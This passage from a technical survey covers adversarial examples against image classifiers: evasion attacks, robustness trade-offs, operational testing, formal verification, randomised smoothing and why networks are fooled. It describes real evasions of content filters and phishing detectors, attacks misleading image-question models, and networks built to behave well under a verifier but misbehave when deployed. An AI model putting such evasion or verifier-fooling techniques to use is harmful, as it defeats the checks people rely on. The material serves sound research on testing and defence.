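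The argument is more convincing about what attackers are likely to do than about how much harm would result. Human drivers will notice a fallen sign and somebody will report it, while a sign that looks normal to people but is misread by cars could stay up for months. The example does show that testing the classifier alone can miss the easiest attack on the car, since a fallen sign can cause a crash even if the classifier labels everything correctly.

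### The test set attack

An attacker can also submit unmodified images and wait for the classifier to get one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. As in any random testing, the wait depends on the error rate: a classifier that gets one image in ten wrong makes its first error after ten images on average. The usual rules don't forbid this attack, and every defence the researchers surveyed was open to it because each made some errors on its test set.

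One example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These people presumably had no special expertise and knew nothing about the model.

The test set attack suits someone who will accept any error and can keep trying. It's useless to someone who needs to get one particular photograph past a filter, or someone a website bans after the first failed upload. Still, many defences raise the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this simplest of attacks easier.

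### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, covers 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboards, the newest from 2024. It compares each robust model's clean accuracy with that reported for an ordinary model with the same architecture. Comparing with the best ordinary model of any design gives larger gaps, averaging 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, but part of that difference comes from better architectures rather than from the training method.

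The study found an architecture match for 184 of the models. In 94 cases, nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, so the study used the figure for a related architecture. The table gives average gaps with and without these stand-ins. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to ordinary models, all matches | Gap, exact matches only |
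|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

The 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. VanillaBench lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in has an accuracy of 95.34%, exactly what the study reports for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The exact matches avoid this problem, but CIFAR-100 has only ten of them.

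These averages also include old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, so someone choosing a robust model today would lose less accuracy than the average loss. But only two robust models beat their matched ordinary model, each by about 0.4 points.

Under the test set attack, the average robust ImageNet model makes its first error after 3.7 ordinary images, compared with 5.4 for an ordinary model that is 8.5 percentage points more accurate.

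### How common attacks must be

A robust model makes more errors on unaltered images and fewer on attacked ones, so the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, g the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up, and b the accuracy it gains on altered inputs. Per input, it adds (1 − q)·g errors and avoids q·b. It therefore makes fewer errors overall when

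q > g/(g + b).

Suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, so b is the robust model's accuracy under attack. With the ImageNet averages, the break-even point is 8.52/(8.52 + 46.69), or 15.4%. Out of 10,000 images with no attacks, the ordinary model makes 1,836 errors and the robust one 2,688. If attackers alter 5% of the images, the ordinary model does better, with 2,244 errors against 2,820. At 20%, the robust model does better, with 3,217 errors against 3,469.

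For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 4–5% with the ℓ2 budget and 12–13% with the ℓ∞ budget. For CIFAR-100 it gives 30–35%, and each range depends on which gap one uses. Few classifiers face attacks on that scale.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar 2018 comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One of the robust models in that comparison was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another did better than the ordinary model under attack but was never the best choice, because the ordinary model beat it when attacks were rare and the first robust model beat it when they were common.

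This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

q > g/(g + k·b).

With k = 100, the break-even point for ImageNet falls from 15.4% to 0.18%, or about one image in 550. A bank or an airport might reasonably set k that high. But the value of b holds only if attackers keep to the small changes used in the test. If they use other changes that the robust model handles no better than the ordinary one, b is zero and no rate of attack justifies the loss of accuracy.

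Goodfellow, who disagrees with his co-authors about some of this, accepts that such a calculation is needed. He thinks it is too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He would choose between models by approximating the conditions in which they will be used.

### Testing by operational profile

Software engineers use operational testing to estimate how reliable a software system will be after release. *DeepSample* (2024) defines it as selecting or generating test cases according to an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over inputs that describes how people will use the system.

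The method gives low priority to failures that almost never happen. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues cite a finding that in some conventional software systems, about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. Spending a limited budget on finding those bugs would do little for users. Zhao and colleagues argue that the same is true of adversarial examples that no user is likely to encounter.

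If the profile divides use into situations, the expected harm per use is

H = Σᵢ pᵢ · eᵢ · hᵢ,

where pᵢ is how often situation i occurs, eᵢ is the error rate in it, and hᵢ is the average harm from an error. The table shows invented figures for a classifier that reads a million road signs.

| Situation | Share of signs | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
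| Rain at night | 9.9% | 2% | 1,980 |
| Signs with adversarial stickers | 0.1% | 90% | 900 |

The classifier nearly always fails when the stickers are present, but halving its error rate in night rain would prevent more errors than solving the sticker problem completely. Solving the sticker problem would prevent more harm if vandals chose the most dangerous junctions and each error there did ten times as much harm, since the sticker errors would then be as harmful as 9,000 ordinary errors.

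Drawing test cases strictly by the profile finds few failures, for the same reasons that favour a worst-case search. Testers can instead pick the cases most likely to fail and correct for this afterwards. If they include night-time rain ten times as often as it occurs, each error in those conditions counts for a tenth as much. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) applies this kind of sampling to neural networks to find the failures most likely to occur in use.

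Zhao and colleagues propose combining the profile with an adversarial search. They would start from images that are both common in use and likely to lie near errors, then use the gradient to look for natural-looking changes that cause an error. Their paper describes a plan and reports no results, but it shows that a tester can use worst-case search methods without treating every error as equally important.

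Judging harm requires more detail than a count of errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. A false alarm makes the car intervene needlessly, while a missed alarm lets a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one narrow set of conditions, such as a dry day at a city junction with traffic lights, and makes two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 similarly rates a hazard by its severity, exposure to the situation in which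 it arises, and how controllable it is.

The profile is hard to know. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The expected score is 87.3% for a user if nine tenths of their questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but 58.8% if those proportions are reversed. A score on a public test set also depends on the set's mix of images, which is a guess about use unless somebody has checked it. Records from real use help, but they may contain few examples of an important group, and the mix can change after release.

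### Attackers change the profile

The main objection to this method is that an operational profile describes past use, and attackers can change the inputs a system receives. Once somebody discovers a sticker that makes the classifier err, others can copy it, and a situation that made up 0.1% of the profile may soon make up far more of the inputs. An error's past frequency is therefore a poor guide to its future frequency if someone benefits from causing it.

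Supporters of operational testing largely accept this. Zhao and colleagues leave attackers out of their method because a distribution over inputs can't easily capture what attackers will do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise separates reliability from security, which, unlike reliability, requires analyzing a malicious actor.

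How serious the objection is depends on whether attackers choose their method before or after the defender trains a model. Gilmer and colleagues note that if they choose it before, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If they choose it after studying the finished model, there is no fixed distribution to collect examples from. Spam filtering alternates between these situations, and a filter that is a week behind is mostly a nuisance. Waiting to learn from the first successful attack is more dangerous for a car maker.

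Documented attacks support the objection, but they look very different from the small perturbations in most tests. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese social media sites and found over 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. The advertisers had added noise and texture, blurred parts of the picture, or converted it to greyscale, which defeats filters that look for skin colour. Anyone could see the changes. Of these images, 35.6% got past all four filters tried. This figure overstates the advertisers' success, because the researchers counted only images that had got past at least one filter.

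These altered advertisements made up about one image in a thousand, far below the break-even rates for the average robust model. A website may care much more about mistakes on them than about ordinary mistakes, which would lower the break-even rates. But heavy blurring and a change to greyscale are well outside the usual budgets, so robust accuracy within those budgets is a poor guide to how well a model would handle these images.

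Phishing sites, which imitate real companies' pages to steal passwords, provide a larger and more recent sample. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 phishing pages and tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. They ran one detector only on a smaller sample because it needs a lot of computation and paid Google searches. The detectors did worse than their developers had reported. The attackers' methods included removing a logo, changing its colour, and writing "facebook" in capital letters.

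Not all of the failures came from such tricks. One detector, Phishpedia, caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands on its list, and 88.0% after the researchers added more recent logos. On the full collection, which included brands not on the list, it caught 70.5%. Companies redesign their logos and criminals move on to new brands, so a detector can start to miss more phishing pages even if nobody studies its weaknesses. A test on recent phishing pages would reveal both kinds of failure, which a search for small pixel changes to old pages would probably miss.

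In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for incidents caused by adversarial examples of the kind researchers study, and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They also examined a phishing detector in use at a security company. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

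This is weaker evidence than it may seem. People are unlikely to report attacks they can't see, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it still relies on their work rather than a new search. It does give a plausible reason, which is that outsiders don't have these detectors' gradients and can't easily query them.

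Attackers do sometimes search systematically. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed real cases and found a common pattern in which attackers first look for a way to query the model as often as they like, for instance through a copy of it on a phone. They may then try blurring, cropping or misspelling until something works. A tester could imitate this by searching over visible changes using only the model's answers, without needing gradients or keeping the changes small.

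There is now also a plausible case in which the change to an image must be hard to see. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, studied models that answer questions about images, which people use to check whether a news photograph is genuine or to compare products. If someone alters the picture so that the model identifies it as something else, the user sees an ordinary photograph next to a confident but false answer. A visible change would warn the user. Well-known methods were enough to mislead several commercial models.

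Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, and the attacker could choose which picture to alter, which the usual rules don't allow. The demonstrations still counter the claim that no real system gives an attacker a reason to hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that such a case might appear. They advised testing against that particular case, using evidence from the system concerned, rather than returning to small perturbations in general.

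## The case for proofs and statistical bounds

Worst-case searches and records of use can both find errors. When they find none, the classifier may have none, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places. In their 2017 blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They explain this in terms of bounds. Finding n inputs that make a system fail shows that at least n such inputs exist, but vouching for the system's security requires knowing that at most n exist, which unsuccessful attacks can't establish.

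On this view, a safety claim needs either a proof that covers every input in a stated region or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Statistical learning theory provides such limits for ordinary test error, but Goodfellow and Papernot note that the limits are so conservative that engineers rarely use them. Most research has therefore gone into proofs about small regions around particular images.

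A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. It is sound if every property it reports as true really is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an attack can serve as a complete but unsound verifier. If a tester declares a network robust whenever PGD finds no adversarial example, every robust network will pass, but so will some that aren't robust.

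### Verifying a network with two units

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which makes it the function max(0, z). A made-up network with two of them, applied to an image with two pixels, is enough to show how a verifier works:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂.

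The label is "plain" if the score s is positive and "striped" otherwise. The seed image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.3, so its label is "plain". The verifier has to decide whether changing each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 can alter that label.

It starts by bounding each layer in turn. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is inconclusive because it allows a negative score without showing that one occurs. The calculation treated h₁ and h₂ as independent, but they can't both be 0.2, because z₂ is always −z₁.

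The verifier then splits the problem according to whether z₁ is negative. If it isn't, h₂ is zero, h₁ equals z₁, and the score is 0.3 − z₁, which is at least 0.1. If z₁ is negative, h₁ is zero, h₂ equals z₂, and the score is again at least 0.1. These two cases cover every permitted image, which proves that no permitted change alters the label.

With ε = 0.2, the same steps give a lowest score of −0.1 in each case. The first case reaches this score at the image (0.7, 0.3). Running the network on that image gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the label "striped", so the verifier returns the image as a counterexample. The exact limit for this seed image is ε = 0.15.

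Splitting on a ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so splitting on 20 of them can produce about a million. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly for every network.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The CROWN family of verifiers replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, max(0, z) is at most 0.1 + z/2. Adding this bound for both units gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. Since z₁ and z₂ cancel, h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.1. This proves the result for ε = 0.1 without splitting.

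### What the competitions settled

According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first such verifier, from 2010, handled networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. An annual competition now tests verifiers on problems that each consist of a network, a region of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

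The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
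| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network here, but its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and those in which only a few pixels can change are much easier to verify. The transformers are far smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsettled at a perturbation budget of 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find than for ReLUs alone.

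These proportions also differ from what a tester would get on ordinary test images, because the CIFAR-100 problems leave out images that a basic verifier could settle. The transformer problems also leave out any image on which PGD could fool the classifier with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

This selection matters because the organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but have no such check for a proof. They accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This could be a real advance, but with the vulnerable images removed, a faulty verifier could get the same score. In 2024, members of another team found that the verifier Marabou was giving unsound results on transformers.

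Eight of the 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 competition received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner received one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool received 94. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and received no penalties. Two researchers had created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

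### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in a product. Verifiers usually analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers. These have limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ comes to 0 because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 comes to 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in different orders on different machines, or even in different runs on the same machine.

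The competition's organisers have met a mild form of this problem. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, to allow for rounding, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region, but they acknowledge that an input very close to a boundary may still get different labels on different systems.

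Szász and colleagues exploited this gap by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and change their behaviour, for instance by swapping the two classes. A network can do this by using the result of the sum above, 0 or 1, as a switch. A verifier can certify such a network because it behaves well in exact arithmetic, even though the deployed version misbehaves. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still apply to the exact network and not the deployed one.

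This is a serious problem for a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. It is less worrying for developers who train their own, since somebody has to plant the switch and know enough about the target machine. In an ordinary network, rounding should mostly matter when two labels have almost equal scores. An accuracy test on the deployed system would also expose a network that swaps its classes there, so the real system still needs testing even when there is a proof. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as one way to get proofs that hold in practice.

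### Randomised smoothing

Large networks are difficult to verify because a verifier has to follow the calculation through every layer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by proving something about a vote instead. Given any classifier f, they define a new classifier g that returns the label f is most likely to give when random noise is added to the image:

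g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and note the most common label.
2. Make a much larger batch of new copies and count how often f gives that label.
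3. From this count, calculate a lower limit p on the label's true probability, at a chosen confidence level such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The vote has the same winner for every image within an ℓ2 distance R of the original. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

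The formula comes from working out how badly a small shift could affect the vote. Of all the classifiers that give label A to a fraction p of the noisy copies, the most fragile has a flat boundary between A and everything else, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. If an attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards this boundary, A's share of the vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the worked case, a move of length 1 leaves A with Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, of the vote. The share falls to one half when r equals R. No other classifier with the same p loses more than this, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how f works or how large it is.

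A finite sample makes the radius smaller. If f gives the same label to 9,900 out of 10,000 noisy copies, the estimated probability is 0.99, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9865, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the certified radius would be only about 1.6. The certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so it is a statistical guarantee about every nearby image rather than a strict proof.

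Cohen and colleagues used this method to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. Exact verification has not come close to this for networks of that size. The method requires thousands of runs of the network for each image, and it lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the range from black to white, so f has to learn to recognise very noisy pictures. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes f's predictions less consistent, which lowers p.

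### Bounding the share of changes that fail

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the requirement that every permitted change must leave the label correct. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, presents it as a balance between average and worst-case performance. A classifier is probabilistically robust at an image x with correct label y if

P(f(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ,

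where δ is a random change from a stated distribution, such as all changes within an ℓ∞ budget with equal probability, and ρ is the share of failures the tester will tolerate. If ρ is 0.001, one change in a thousand may cause an error.

A statistical bound on how often random changes cause errors is much easier to check than worst-case robustness. If about 3,000 random changes cause no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such changes would cause one, whatever the size of the network. Requiring only a low error rate also gives developers more freedom, because a network that must withstand every change may have to give up accuracy on ordinary images to prevent errors from a few changes that would never occur by chance.

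Probabilistic robustness is little use against an attacker who computes gradients to choose changes, rather than choosing them at random. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST network, which withstood random noise but not smaller adversarial changes, would probably have passed a test of probabilistic robustness with a very small ρ. Even ρ = 0 doesn't exclude adversarial examples, because it permits any set of failures with zero total probability, such as a single point under a uniform distribution of changes. Probabilistic robustness suits noise, vibration and other accidents, provided that the chosen distribution resembles them.

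Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of evidence to get a stronger result. If f gives the correct label to 99% of noisy copies of an input, it is probabilistically robust with ρ = 0.01 under that noise, but an attacker can still pick a change from the remaining 1%. If the system instead returns the majority vote over noisy copies, the attacker has to change the majority, and no change shorter than R can do that.

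### Chosen images, chosen changes and lost accuracy

Goodfellow and Papernot identify two limits of proofs about neighbourhoods. First, nobody can list in advance every image around which the label should stay the same, so a verifier checks the neighbourhoods of only a sample. Second, these neighbourhoods, like the perturbation budgets in attacks, leave out many other images that should get the same label.

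The first limit is less severe if the system can verify each image as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph by less than R before submitting it, and randomised smoothing certifies a radius of R around the changed version. The original then lies within that radius, so it gets the same label. The attack therefore did not change the label, though the label may have been wrong from the start. Some uses, such as checking a passport photograph, allow time for thousands of runs per image, but a car's camera hardly does.

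The second limit, which is harder to avoid, is that a certificate for one norm may guarantee very little under another. If each of the 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet picture changes by just 0.003, which is less than one step out of 255, the ℓ2 change is 1.16. The certificate from the worked case therefore guarantees nothing against an attacker who changes every value by one step.

Certified networks also lose more accuracy than networks that have only withstood attacks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used networks trained to be easy to certify, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The winning verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. CNN-7 is a moderately sized convolutional network. The last column gives the share of images still undecided at the time limit.

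| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the certified network classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with an average of 87.5% for the adversarially trained models in VanillaBench. Those models also have higher robust accuracy, 53.4% compared with 35.5%, although only the certified network's figure is proved. The architectures differ, so not all of the gap in clean accuracy is due to certification. Still, the gap is large enough that few people would choose the certified network for everyday use.

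The undecided images can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, for example, the true robust accuracy of the standard CNN-7 lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and that of the wider network lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. Across all six networks tested this way, 2,994 images reached the time limit, which takes about 35 days of computing on one machine running them in turn.

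### Certifying conditions between test cases

Some researchers address the limits of norms by defining a region by realistic changes. Robey's thesis has a chapter on certifying networks against real-world shifts, and the 2026 competition had problems based on this line of work. In those problems, a generative network turns a digit and a few settings into slanted versions of that digit, and a classifier reads the result. The verifier treats the two networks as one and proves that the label stays correct over a range of settings. Six tools settled all 72 problems. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within that range, so its value depends on how well the generator imitates real variation.

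Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a similar approach to driving. They trained small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, to steer a simulated car from camera images. For each of two roads, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The verifier works the same way even though these networks output steering angles rather than labels.

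At many positions along each road, the researchers captured a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. They then defined a family of blends,

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number, s, at each position instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the steering on each and takes the worst result. A network passes if, whatever value s takes at each position, its average steering error along the road stays below the level that would use up the room in the lane. The error is measured against the network's own steering in clear conditions. One road had 133 positions, so trying just ten values of s at each would require 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

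The researchers also drove every network in the simulator at full-strength fog, night and low sun. The calculation agreed with the driving results in 10 of these 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network failed certification. In the calculation, its errors exceeded the limit only when the strength of the fog or darkness varied from one position to the next in the most harmful way, which never happens in the simulator.

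A network's calculated error can be within the limit when a condition is at full strength but exceed it at an intermediate strength. For one network trained only in clear conditions, the error was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog but 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. For low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. Someone who had checked only the full-strength images would have certified the network for both conditions, which is a good argument for verifying the whole range.

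It is weaker evidence that the method can predict failures on the road. The car left its lane on every lap in these two conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the errors at intermediate strengths. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so something outside the calculation must have taken it off the road. The researchers haven't yet driven the car at intermediate strengths and call their findings about those conditions preliminary.

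A blend of a clear picture and a foggy one may not look like light fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A region that looks realistic to a person may therefore still be the wrong one to verify.

### Checking every input

When a network has only a few inputs, a tester can divide their ranges into a grid and check every point. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified systems that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The correct advice already exists in a table, but the table is too large for current aircraft computers, so the networks serve as a compressed copy.

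| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers compared each network's advice with the table at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system would look for a stored correction first and use the network only if there was none. The combined system agrees with the table at all 38.6 million points, even though the vertical networks alone get roughly 800,000 of them wrong. A less accurate network would need more storage but would be no less safe. The researchers could also train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, because the training set included every grid point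 and so left no unseen inputs to generalise to.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds any reading between them to the nearest point and gives the advice stored there, whereas the original systems interpolate between neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that divided the space into 304,000 boxes and formally verified each one. This covered the values in between, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter. The 2026 version also fixes both aircraft's speeds in its horizontal system, and a full-scale grid for that system would have about 1.2 billion points per network.

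Checking every possible input is infeasible for images. With the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can set each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture to as many as 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. Exhaustive checking also needs a correct answer for every input. Christensen and colleagues had these answers because a table already defined the right advice, but nobody has decided the right label for most possible arrangements of pixels.

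## What the failures reveal about how a classifier decides

A search for the worst input finds an image that the classifier mislabels, but doesn't explain the error. A developer needs that explanation to choose a fix. If the network has memorised faults in its training data, better data or shorter training may help. If it relies on patterns that do predict the label but that people can't see, removing those patterns may reduce accuracy. Researchers have tested several explanations, and none accounts for all the evidence.

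### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that networks are too linear. In the three-pixel example, the attack moved every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowered the score. For a linear classifier with weights wᵢ, such a change moves the weighted sum of the pixel values by

ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

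where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε is the same for small and large images, but the effect grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.01 in size and ε is the usual 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned change would therefore relabel an image whose score is 0.5 above the boundary, while the random change almost certainly would not.

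The aligned change is √n times as effective as random noise of the same size, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10, 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for an ImageNet picture. To match it, random noise on the CIFAR-10 image would have to change each value by about 1.7, when values only run from 0 to 1. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' networks withstood random noise much larger than the adversarial changes that fooled them, and why training on noise helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and these still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, about as many as an ordinary network and far more than an adversarially trained one.

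Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from piecewise linear parts such as ReLUs, which make them easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, the network's scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly. Once the wrong label appeared, it persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than isolated points.

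Truly linear classifiers are just as easy to fool. One that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the digits after they were altered with ε = 0.25. Averaging several networks doesn't remove the weakness either, although it should if the weakness came from random quirks in each network. An ensemble of twelve networks misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one member.

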